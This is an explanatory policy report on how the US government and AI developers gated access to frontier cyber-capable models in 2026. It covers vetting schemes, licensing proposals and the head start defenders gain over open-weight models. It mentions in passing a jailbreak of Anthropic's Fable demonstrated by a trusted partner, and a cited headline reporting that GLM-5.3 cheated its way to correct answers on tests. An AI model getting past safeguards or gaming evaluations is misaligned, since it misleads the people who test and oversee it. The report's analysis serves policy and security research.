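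On 17 July CNBC reported that Gold Eagle had a second, more powerful role. Constantin (2026) relays the claim, from two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now dictating which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the companies' partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak would need government approval. Quartz (2026), also citing CNBC, described Gold Eagle as a central body with authority over who gets access to new models. The White House replied that participation was "voluntary".

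The published order does not give Gold Eagle that authority. The clause creating it covers only finding and fixing flaws. Section 3 covers the choice of trusted partners, and there the government is supposed to work jointly with developers. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* also treats the two as separate. CNBC's sources may have been mistaken about which body was involved, or officials may have given Gold Eagle a role beyond the one in the order. Either way, the claim that the government was choosing partners is credible, because it had already approved a list of users for Mythos 5 and reportedly done the same for GPT-5.6.

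Companies wanted to join the list but didn't know how. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggested that membership might be one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America, and reported confusion about the programme outside the administration. Early access can help a company's business as well as its security, because the company may be able to start building products on a model before its competitors can use it.

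### The unpublished framework

At the White House on 4 August, the administration presented the leading AI companies with its framework for previewing models. The companies agreed to it, but the administration did not plan to publish it. Most of what the public knows comes from people familiar with the discussions and from press reports, which Nolan (2026) brought together in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

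According to these accounts, the framework covers models that have closed weights, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national-security risks. One person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined the last two criteria. A developer can voluntarily submit such a model for up to 30 days before release, preferably when it is almost ready to launch. Officials from several agencies review it. The model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the developer may have to limit its own employees' use during the review.

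This last rule would restrict customers' access and also limit internal deployment, which few governance proposals have dealt with. But the limit would last no more than 30 days and apply only to models that developers choose to submit.

The framework appears to leave out open-weight models. Their developers would face fewer obstacles, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. The government would also have no review of open models from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which are among those that concern US officials most.

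As of December 2026, the government helps Anthropic review applications for Specialized Access, the top tier of its cyber programme. That arrangement covers only one company's customers and does not show how the preview framework works now. Because the framework is still private, outsiders cannot reliably tell whether officials have changed the August terms or how often companies have used them.

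### Objections and the government's reasons

The most immediate dispute was over whether Amazon's finding justified the order of 12 June. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the administration's side. He said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a serious jailbreak and that Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw Fable. He added that the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work, and that export controls were a reluctant last resort.

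Anthropic said that the jailbreak was narrow and revealed only minor flaws. It later tested other models on the same tasks and found that several weaker ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the code that exploited one of them. If these results are right, barring foreigners from Fable did not keep this capability from them.

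Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a commercial interest in the outcome, but the government published no evidence for its more alarming account. The way the dispute ended fits both accounts. Anthropic made the fix that Sacks said it had refused to make, and the government accepted a better filter for a technique that Anthropic considered minor.

Critics across the political spectrum objected to the secrecy of the process. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants stronger AI rules, argued that a rulebook cannot protect the public if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes such rules, complained of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Keeping the cyber test itself secret makes sense, because developers could train their models to perform in a particular way on questions they had seen. But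 that does not justify the government hiding its criteria for choosing partners or giving rejected organisations no published way to appeal.

Secret criteria also make favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, imagines the administration giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election while refusing the Democrats. It does not claim this has happened, but cites the administration's record of punishing opponents and the Pentagon's existing dispute with Anthropic as reasons to take the possibility seriously.

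RUSI emphasises that companies negotiating alone are in a weak position. In its view, a company already in conflict with Washington can hardly refuse a voluntary request when the government has just issued a compulsory one. Officials could still ask for access under a common published standard, but a company could then point to the limits that also applied to its competitors.

Most of these critics accept that the government should have some power. Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law. The Center for American Progress proposes a temporary power to restrict models, subject to public disclosure and court review. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency in charge rather than the national-security agencies.

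### Europe's powers and the reaction abroad

The EU also claims a right to examine powerful models, but its powers are public. According to RUSI, Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act allow the EU's AI Office to request information and documents from developers and to evaluate general-purpose models itself or through independent experts.

The European approach also has gaps. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate access", but the code doesn't define the term. RUSI reports that companies are reluctant to open their models to the AI Office because it is a regulator. The AI Office could examine a model under the Act, but that would not guarantee that Europeans can use it or reverse an American order to stop serving European customers.

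Allied leaders could have raised the problem early, at the mid-June G7 summit in Evian, France, which the heads of several AI companies also attended. According to RUSI, they did not discuss the order, and the meeting produced little beyond general remarks about cooperation. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) reported that the idea of "tech sovereignty", meaning less reliance on American companies, was still prominent at the summit. Leaders also knew they could not ignore the world's best models and use only their own.

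Kerry (2026) argued in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* that the order also conflicted with the administration's aim of selling American AI abroad. A foreign bank that builds its fraud checks on a model Washington can switch off overnight needs a replacement ready. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argued that the reversal on 30 June was part of the problem, because such volatility undercuts international work on AI safety.

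The order covered only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so Glasswing's members abroad kept access to the older Mythos Preview. These members reportedly included ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Their access to Mythos 5 then depended on talks between Anthropic and the US government, in which they had no formal role.

Britain and the EU were also planning alternatives. A group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced plans to design what they called Britain's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". The European Commission proposed a Technological Sovereignty Package to support European AI tools and the computing infrastructure they need. RUSI presents these plans as part of an existing push for sovereignty that the cut-off intensified, and doubts that they will bring full independence.

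Countries without the money to build a frontier model can use open-weight models instead. RUSI expects American restrictions to make these models more attractive, even if they are somewhat less capable. It thinks China could benefit. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Qwen, an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

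## What are the arguments for and against gated or licensed access?

Researchers had worked out the main argument for gated access years before the restricted releases of 2026. It concerns misuse by customers, and runs roughly like this:

1. Some capabilities help attackers and defenders alike.
2. Vetting separates defenders from attackers better than chance.
3. A developer that hosts its model can monitor approved users and revoke their access.
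4. Controlled access therefore keeps most of the benefit of a release and removes some of the harm.

The argument also depends on an unlisted assumption, that people who fail the vetting cannot easily get an equivalent model elsewhere.

Vetting applicants is useful if it does better than chance, but how useful depends on who gets through and what they can do. Suppose 9,900 defenders and 100 attackers apply to use a model, and the company approves 5,940 of the defenders (60%) and ten of the attackers (10%). If every defender does equal good and every attacker equal harm, vetting keeps 60% of the benefit and removes 90% of the harm. But the ten attackers who got through are probably more skilled than the ninety who didn't, so they may account for much more than a tenth of the harm. Ten attackers are also too many if a single misuse could kill thousands of people.

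### Where critics dispute the argument

Few people deny that many capabilities are useful to both attackers and defenders. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives the example of automated penetration testing. People disagree about which side gains more when both have the same model. According to *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025), attackers gain more, for three reasons. They can tolerate failed attempts better than defenders can, defenders need time and resources to deploy fixes, and AI provides the scale attackers mainly want but often lacks the reliability defenders need.

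The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are more optimistic. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they point out that automated tools have for years been far better than unaided people at finding software flaws. Anyone could download these tools, yet they became central to defence, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they test. If AI models follow the same pattern, gating access prevents less harm and hinders defenders more. If attackers gain more than defenders from equal access, the case for excluding attackers is stronger, although unreliable models would also limit what defenders could do with a head start.

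In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and his co-author David Lie doubt that gated access preserves most of a model's benefit. They accept that it made sense for Anthropic to give Mythos Preview to the largest software vendors first. But language models work best on software such as major browsers and the Linux kernel, which resembles the code they were trained on. They are probably weaker on medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking systems. An attacker who knows one of those fields could supply the missing expertise, while many of the defenders who know it had no access to the model. Schneier and Lie argue that fifty companies cannot replace the expertise of the whole research community.

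Revoking a user's access stops future requests, but it does not recover an exploit that the user has already saved. None of the four steps restrains the developer itself, which worries pause advocates such as Barnett.

### Structured access and differential access

Shevlane describes structured access, the theory behind hosted models, as restricting how people use a model and preventing them from escaping those restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. For example, a developer can prohibit people from using the model to write malware, and keep the weights on its own servers so that users can't modify them.

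Keeping a model's weights private protects the company's property but does little for public safety without limits on how the model is used. Those limits in turn depend on protection against modification, because otherwise a user can retrain the model to ignore them.

Structured access describes how to control a model but does not settle who should get which capabilities. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy addresses that question for cybersecurity with an approach it calls "differential access". In *Asymmetry by Design*, the institute criticises developers for often restricting a capability because of the harm it could do, without asking whether important defenders could use it safely. It recommends that developers promote access to low-risk capabilities, manage access to medium-risk ones, and deny access to the most dangerous by default while still helping selected defenders.

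To choose among them, a developer first assesses the model's cyber skills. The institute suggests a scale based on the UK AI Security Institute's capability levels, from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). A model's overall score is its highest score in any area, so a model that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another is a 5. The developer then assesses possible users on their maturity (how well and securely they could use the model) and their criticality (how much others depend on them).

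In one example arrangement, major operating-system makers and security vendors get the model with minimal safeguards. Smaller security firms and researchers can get a working demonstration of an exploit but not a detailed plan for attacking a particular target. Everyone else gets the ordinary model, which refuses to provide either.

The institute also warns that denying everyone access can be dangerous. If a state or company develops strong offensive AI while most defenders have nothing comparable, the defenders will be unprepared when somebody uses or steals it. The report calls this an "offensive overhang".

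Three of its four example schemes resemble programmes that companies set up in 2026:

- A developer convenes a small group of important defenders to find and fix flaws quickly, much as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing.
- A developer lets verified security researchers make requests that its filters would normally block, as OpenAI does in Trusted Access for Cyber.
- The model's owner tests other organisations' systems for them and reports the weaknesses. Anthropic's approved security products are a milder version, because their customers get findings and repairs but cannot direct the model.

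The remaining scheme would support companies that make security products for the energy sector. Many power companies have few AI specialists, so simply giving them a login would achieve little.

The resemblance shows that differential access is practical, but not that it reduces attacks. The institute itself wrote that nobody had studied the threats enough to decide which schemes were appropriate. It also wanted research on how attackers would respond, since some might hack the approved defenders to reach the model.

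### The three-tier model

Toh and Jain's model, from autumn 2026, applies beyond cybersecurity. Its principle is that access to a system should become narrower and more conditional as its capability, autonomy and potential for harm increase. Toh and Jain divide AI systems into three tiers:

| | Tier 1: AI for Learning | Tier 2: AI for Exploration | Tier 3: Full-Scale Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
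| Purpose | Education and AI literacy | Research, development and experiments | The most capable and consequential work |
| Capability | Deliberately limited | Substantial, but below the frontier | At or near the frontier |
| Who gets access | Anyone, even anonymously | Users who meet conditions that tighten with capability, such as registration | Vetted organisations, for approved purposes |
| Weights | Open | Open or gated | Not available for public download |
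| Records | None required | User identity and usage | Identity, full logs and the origin of the system |

A regulator would score each system from 1 to 3 on four measures: its capability, its autonomy, how consequential its field of use is, and its intended use and safety record. The highest score would decide the system's tier.

A tutoring program that is only moderately capable might belong in Tier 2. If it could also act for days without supervision, sending messages and spending a school's money, that autonomy would push it towards Tier 3, even if it were labelled educational.

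Toh and Jain also express the breadth of access as a number X, from 0 (nobody has access) to 1 (anyone can download the system anonymously). They cap X at a limit that falls as capability, autonomy or consequences increase and rises with demonstrated safety. The limit reaches zero at a capability ceiling, above which they say nobody should build the system. The formula gives the direction of each effect but not its size, and their curves are only illustrations, so a regulator would still have to choose the numbers.

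This access model appears stricter than current practice. A good safety record can widen access within a tier but cannot move a system to a lower one. If a regulator judged Anthropic's Fable 5.2 to be at the frontier, the rule would take it off general sale and reserve it for vetted organisations. Most of its users would lose access because of capabilities that its safeguards already make hard for them to use.

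### Licensing developers, models and users

Companies can set up the schemes described so far on their own, but licensing needs a law. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, considered requiring licences at two stages. A deployment licence would work like drug approval, with the developer showing that a model meets safety standards before releasing it widely. A development licence would apply earlier and might require protection against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run.

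Anderljung and colleagues had three reasons for considering licensing at the development stage, before a model's release. Thieves can steal an unreleased model, staff and paid testers already use it, and its developer may never intend to release it. As a precedent, the United States requires special certification for experimental aircraft, even for test flights. But they thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest AI, and warned that it might be excessive for the models of 2023.

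According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and RAND's chief executive Jason Matheny told the US Senate that they favoured licensing. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed requiring licensed developers to manage risks, test models before deployment and report harmful incidents. The regulator they proposed could also audit companies that applied for a licence.

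People often discuss licensing as if it were one policy, but a licence can apply to a developer, a model or a user:

| Licence | What it controls | Who would issue it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which companies may train frontier models, and with what security | A national regulator | A licensed company may still build something dangerous, and foreign companies may ignore the rule |
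| Model | Whether a particular model may go on release, and with what safeguards | A regulator, using its own tests or those of outside experts | Tests can miss a capability, and a licence required only at release comes too late to stop theft or internal misuse |
| User | Who may use a capability, and for what | A regulator, or an independent body it authorises | Approved users can share or lose their credentials, and small defenders may not qualify |

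For Heron, the imaginary model from earlier that finds flaws in hospital software, a developer licence could require its maker to secure the weights before training begins. A model licence would let a regulator delay its release after a worrying test. Only a user licence would let the regulator decide whether a particular security firm could run it on a hospital's network. A government that wanted all these controls would need all three licences, which would give it more work and more chances to make a wrong decision.

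User licences already exist for other dangerous things. Most people in the US who hold or work with certain pathogens and toxins must register with the government, pass a security assessment and accept inspections. For AI, companies have mostly vetted users privately. The Commerce Department's letter of 26 June, which let named organisations use Mythos 5, came closer to a legal user licence.

### Incumbents and newcomers

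Licensing can protect established companies from competition. This worry was easy to understand when Altman supported licensing, because OpenAI was already a leading developer and could afford to comply. His commercial interest is a reason to check who wrote the licence conditions, though it does not make the policy wrong.

Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, accept that regulation can strengthen incumbents. They suggest subsidies to help smaller companies comply. To prevent companies from capturing their regulator, they propose drawing on independent experts, including a wide range of groups in rulemaking, and making officials wait before taking jobs in the industry they regulated.

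These remedies could work reasonably well for developers. A company that can pay for a frontier training run can probably pay for safety paperwork, so a licence limited to frontier models would rarely be the main obstacle to entry. Regulatory capture is harder to prevent, because the leading companies employ many of the people who understand the technology.

The remedies do less for companies that need to use the models. A security start-up may lose business to an approved competitor whose product runs on a model the start-up cannot buy, and help with compliance costs does nothing for the start-up if it is not eligible to apply. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* described access to models as a new source of competitive advantage, alongside talent, data and infrastructure. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy acknowledged that favouring some defenders could raise antitrust problems, but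 left them for others to study. The objection is therefore stronger against gating users than against licensing frontier developers.

### Attackers with other models

Gating a model has little effect on attackers who can use other models instead. Schneier and Lie report that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published Mythos findings with smaller, cheaper public models. RUSI cites a case from late 2025 in which Chinese state-backed hackers automated most of an operation against about thirty targets by connecting a commercially available model to their own software.

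Neither case shows that restricting the strongest model is pointless. Reproducing a known flaw is generally easier than discovering it, because the researcher already knows roughly where to look. The Chinese operation shows what skilled, well-funded people could do with an ordinary model, but a better model might have let them attack more targets, or let less skilled people do the same.

Supporters of gated access can also accept that some attackers will get around it. Toh and Jain expect weights to leak and some developers to publish theirs regardless. They claim only that restrictions make the spread of frontier models harder and less frequent. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argues that because no restriction can keep every adversary out, developers must also actively help defenders.

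This reply holds for attackers with limited money and skill. It is much weaker for intelligence services, which may develop their own model or steal one. Even against ordinary criminals, how much a gate helps depends on how long public models take to match the gated one and how many systems defenders repair before then.

### Science behind a gate

Researchers have long argued that open models benefit science because others can study them, build on them and check the results. In Nature's *Too dangerous to release* (2026), Helen Toner of Georgetown University expected Mythos to be the first of a series of restricted models. She added that controls like those on defence technology could limit who used the most powerful software.

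Restricted access also makes it hard to judge whether the restriction was necessary. Anthropic reported that security contractors agreed with 89% of Mythos's severity ratings in a sample of its findings. Schneier and Lie replied that the public did not know how often the unfiltered model reported flaws that did not exist. Other researchers had found that similar models that caught almost every real bug also reported plausible but nonexistent ones in correct code. If Mythos did the same, attackers would need more expertise to use it than Anthropic's examples suggested.

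Supporters can respond by including researcher access in their proposals. Schneier and Lie want funded access for academics and civil-society groups. Toh and Jain would require access for auditors and red-teamers (experts who look for ways to misuse a model) in both of their upper tiers.

Giving approved researchers access would help outsiders check a company's claims, provided both sides can agree on how much access is enough. It would help less with reproducibility, because the developer can update or retire a hosted model before anyone repeats the original experiment. Closed models on general sale have the same problem, but gating also limits who can try to repeat the experiment. A developer could reduce both problems by keeping old versions available to approved researchers, though it would have to maintain and secure them.

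### The power of the gatekeeper

Whoever runs a gate decides whose systems to defend first. Schneier and Lie objected that Anthropic, a private company, made that decision for infrastructure used around the world. People who depend on a hospital or power grid outside the programme had no say, although an attack would harm them. Other countries face the same problem. *The Making of a Mythos*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, warned of unequal access and urged India to update or replace old systems in its critical infrastructure.

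Supporters can reply that somebody else could hold the power. Toh and Jain compare three arrangements. Developers can assign tiers themselves, which is quick but leaves nobody independent to check their decisions. Regulators can set thresholds in law, which carries authority but is slow and imprecise. They prefer the third, an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, that certifies systems using published evaluations. Internationally, they want a standards organisation like the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the technical rules of the internet.

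This reply is only partly convincing. An independent body has less commercial interest in its decisions than a developer does, and published rules make favouritism easier to detect. But somebody still has to refuse applicants, and a national institute may favour its own country. Giving the decision to a government does not guarantee accountability either, since US officials approved users in 2026 under unpublished criteria. Toh and Jain concede that restricting frontier access concentrates capability in fewer hands, and say their tiers can reduce this concentration but not remove it.

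### Resilience instead of denial

Narayanan and Kapoor would put less effort into keeping AI capabilities from people and more into preparing society for their spread. They call this resilience, meaning the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. It was their main approach to catastrophic risks in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, and their newer essay applies it to restrictions on AI releases.

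For cybersecurity, Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to fund AI-assisted testing of schools, hospitals and power grids, and to support wider rewards for people who report flaws. For biology, they propose screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking access to dangerous materials. These measures help whether the attacker uses a stolen frontier model, a public one or no AI at all, whereas gated access offers no protection against an attacker who has found a way around it.

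They also fear that restrictions will grow. Nuclear non-proliferation could rely on the difficulty of obtaining enriched uranium, but they see no equivalent physical bottleneck in AI. To prevent anyone from obtaining a capability, a government would eventually have to license releases and restrict open weights. The government might claim similar powers when the next dangerous technology arrived.

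Barnett sees such a bottleneck in the chips needed for training. This helps with a pause, but not with restricting access to a finished model, which still depends on keeping the weights secure and on rivals not publishing an equivalent model.

The two sides partly agree. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access may help in the short run and that evaluations before release could give defenders time to prepare. Supporters of differential access also want defenders to use that time for repairs. Project Glasswing combined restricted access with time for repairs.

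But this compromise works only if the gate stays narrow and temporary. Events in June 2026 gave some support to the fear of expanding powers. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote when the executive order on voluntary testing was still a rumour, and they considered that kind of measure relatively mild. Ten days after the President signed the executive order, Anthropic received a compulsory order. Those controls lasted less than three weeks, however, so the restrictions did not simply keep growing.

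Resilience also has a practical weakness, which its supporters admit. It needs money and cooperation from many agencies, hospitals, utilities and local governments, and the US federal government has a poor record of organising such work. Repairing thousands of hospital systems takes far longer than ordering one AI company to close an account, which an administration can do in an afternoon. If policymakers reject gated access in favour of repairs that never happen, hospitals could end up with neither protection.

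### What a defensible gate needs

Gated access can meet some of these objections if the people running it accept limits on their discretion. RUSI asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are denied access. Five requirements follow from these questions and the objections above.

The criteria for access should be public. Applicants could then prepare for them, and outsiders could compare the rules with the list of people who got in. Only the test questions and fraud checks need to stay secret. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy adds that security researchers have traditionally shared their tools and may not cooperate with a scheme they cannot understand.

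Applicants also need to know why they were refused. A hospital refused because its staff accounts are insecure can secure them and reapply, while one refused because of its location has to find another model or ask its own government to negotiate. If the operator cannot give a full explanation because the reasons involve secret intelligence, it can still name the condition the applicant did not meet.

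An appeal should go to somebody who did not make the first decision. *Asymmetry by Design* suggests that companies could create an access review body with lawyers, cybersecurity experts and people who work on model safety. It could correct mistakes, but it would still answer to the company. An independent reviewer would be better for access that hospitals or utilities depend on, and if a government controls access, courts should be able to review its decisions. Anthropic lets refused applicants reapply after seven days, which helps those who have new evidence but gives little protection to somebody the company misjudged.

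Outside auditors should examine how access is decided as well as the model itself. Schneier and Lie call for independent audits and mandatory publication of overall performance figures, which would help the public judge whether a restriction is justified. Auditors could also check a sample of applications for favouritism and count the attackers who got through. They could estimate how much legitimate work the safeguards blocked, since an operator that measured only misuse could improve its score by refusing more people.

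Finally, each restriction should have an expiry date. A capability that only one company has in April may be widely available by December, and withholding it from defenders after that would do more harm than good. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy recommends regular reviews and wider access as defenders repair existing flaws. An expiry date goes further, because the restriction lapses unless somebody justifies it again. If the model is still unusually dangerous on that date, the operator can renew the restriction for another fixed period and publish its evidence.

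## Does gating give defenders enough time?

How long a gate needs to last depends on how quickly other people can build an equivalent model, and how quickly defenders can repair their systems in the meantime. The security case for gating then becomes a subtraction:

*Useful head start = head start − repair time*

The head start begins when vetted defenders get a capability and ends when attackers get a comparable one. Repair time covers finding a flaw, writing and testing a fix, and installing it on the affected machines. If the head start is longer than the repair time, defenders finish before attackers can start. If it is shorter, the difference is the number of days attackers have to exploit unrepaired flaws.

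### A worked example

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model and, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, described it as a step up from earlier frontier models.

GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, is a reasonable candidate for the end date. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced it on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks of safety work. On that schedule, anyone could download it from 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

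Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test built on real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. By that measure, the head start was 143 days.

The table compares this figure with head starts of four and seven months, the two ends of AISI's estimate of how far open models trail on cyber tasks. The repair times are invented, to show how the sum behaves:

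| Software, with assumed days to find, fix and install | Head start of 120 days | Head start of 143 days | Head start of 210 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser that updates itself (30 + 14 + 14 = 58) | +62 | +85 | +152 |
| Company server (30 + 30 + 60 = 120) | 0 | +23 | +90 |
| Hospital device (60 + 90 + 180 = 330) | −210 | −187 | −120 |

On these assumptions, the same gate gives a browser maker plenty of time and a hospital far too little. Even with a better bug-finding model, the hospital in the middle column would not have enough time, because installing the fix alone takes 180 days.

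Organisations that joined later had less time. The 150 or so that joined Project Glasswing on 2 June had 87 days before 28 August. For a company server that needs 120 days of work, the result falls from +23 days to −33 days. Some of these organisations would have benefited from fixes that earlier members made to shared software, but they could not start searching their own code until June.

A gate can shorten exposure even when the result is negative. If Anthropic had published the weights in April, attackers would have had the capability from the first day, and the hospital would have been exposed for all 330 days instead of 187.

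### How far behind are public models?

The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better.

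Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from resampled results. Its lenient test counted an open model as having caught up if the model came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open model's main score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

Epoch warns that both figures may understate the lag. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for public ones. Companies with closed models also do not always release their best ones. The LessWrong forum post *How far behind are open models* compared private and public benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) also found a longer lag when it evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro.

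A model's general ability is only a rough guide to its hacking ability. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported results from two kinds of cyber test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each. On these tasks, Z.ai's earlier model GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February. CAISI independently found the two models comparable in cyber ability.

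AISI's other test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. AISI gives this result less weight because it has few such networks, and the networks lack the active defenders of a real company. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so their true ability is probably slightly higher.

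A later estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* used an index of cyber benchmarks and included GLM-5.3:

| Who measured | What they measured | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | The best available each day | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter test |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
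| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had found that open models released between January and September 2025 lagged by 6 to 10 months in cyber capability, so by its tests the gap has narrowed.

### Has anyone caught up with Mythos?

The average lag between closed and open models may be a poor guide to how long open models will take to match an unusually large jump. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on cyber benchmarks, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. If the closed frontier had followed the trend, it would have reached that level around November 2026. Open models trailing by four to seven months would then have matched it between March and June 2027.

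GLM-5.3 reached that level much sooner on complete ExploitBench exploits, but other results put it further behind. The October cyber index places it level with the closed frontier of early 2026 (counting back from its August launch), before Mythos Preview. ExploitBench also gives partial credit for intermediate steps, and on that scale Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives an average of 76.2% for the leading American models, but that figure comes from tests by AISI and CAISI, so the scores may not be strictly comparable.

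The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios. The model completed three at least once, Irregular's strongest result for an open model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular had seen a similar progression in closed models begin with GPT-5.2, which was released about eight months earlier, in December 2025.

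Irregular also planted flaws in open-source software and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model had memorised contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Closed models also draw on memorised code. A high score on public code may therefore overstate what a model could do against a company's private software.

Together, these results make 143 days a cautious estimate of the head start. An attacker with GLM-5.3 could match Mythos Preview at some exploit work in late August, but probably not across a whole operation. However, open models are improving quickly. Z.ai reported an ExploitBench score of 24.4% for GLM-5.2, and more than double that for GLM-5.3 two months later.

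The head start may have been much shorter for finding flaws than for exploiting them, as Aisle's claims about small public models suggest. Epoch AI also points to curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability in curl and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview did better than the earlier tools.

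Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in building exploits and a less certain one in finding flaws. Its practical advantage in finding flaws was fewer false alarms and better judgments of severity, which save reviewers a lot of work. Gated access therefore gave defenders a clearer lead in showing which flaws were dangerous than in finding them.

### What defenders have repaired

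Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said it fixed 423 security bugs in April after getting access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. These are the company's own figures. In Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), its engineers credit both better models and their own improved methods of steering models and filtering the results, so the increase is not due to the gated model alone.

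Other Glasswing members reported gains that are harder to check. Palo Alto Networks claimed that frontier models, including OpenAI's, did a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. Amazon's cloud business said only that Mythos Preview helped it find "additional opportunities" to strengthen well-tested code.

Epoch AI used the public catalogue of vulnerabilities to make an outside count for 21 notable organisations that had used Mythos Preview through Glasswing. The number of high-severity and critical entries for these organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. Epoch expected the figures to grow because flaws take time to reach the catalogue.

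This confirms that disclosures rose sharply, but it does not show how much of the rise the model caused. Glasswing's usage credits probably also led to more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. Disclosure is also only one stage of a repair, and a catalogue entry does not show how many machines have the fix.

Z.ai's own search shows how far finding vulnerabilities can get ahead of disclosing and fixing them. The company said that its work with security teams in China had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity. According to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*, only 53 of the 2,436, about 2%, were public when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The rest remained secret while Z.ai notified the projects. Some may already have been fixed,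 but Z.ai planned to publish the model's weights about two weeks after the announcement, which left little time to fix the others.

Fixes probably take longest to install on equipment that nobody manages closely. SecureWorld's *Alert* carried a warning that owners of networked cameras, door controls and building heating systems often don't know what they have and seldom patch it. After the release of a smaller GLM-5.3 model, jyn argued in *A year to fix security* that Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak were running out of time. In jyn's view, AI models could now find and fix flaws quickly, so the hard part left was deploying the fixes.

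Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* is more hopeful, describing a turning point after which "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." The curl result gives this some support, since a stronger model found very little in code that people had already checked thoroughly. But Mozilla has a full-time security team, and curl has been audited for years. A hospital supplier with neither advantage would start with a much larger backlog of vulnerabilities.

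### The second race, after a fix appears

A published fix can help attackers before it protects users. An attacker can compare the old code with the new to work out what was wrong, then target machines that have not updated. Security specialists call the time between a fix's release and its installation the patch gap. AI models speed up the attacker's work, so a fix can put users at risk long before a public model could have found the flaw without it.

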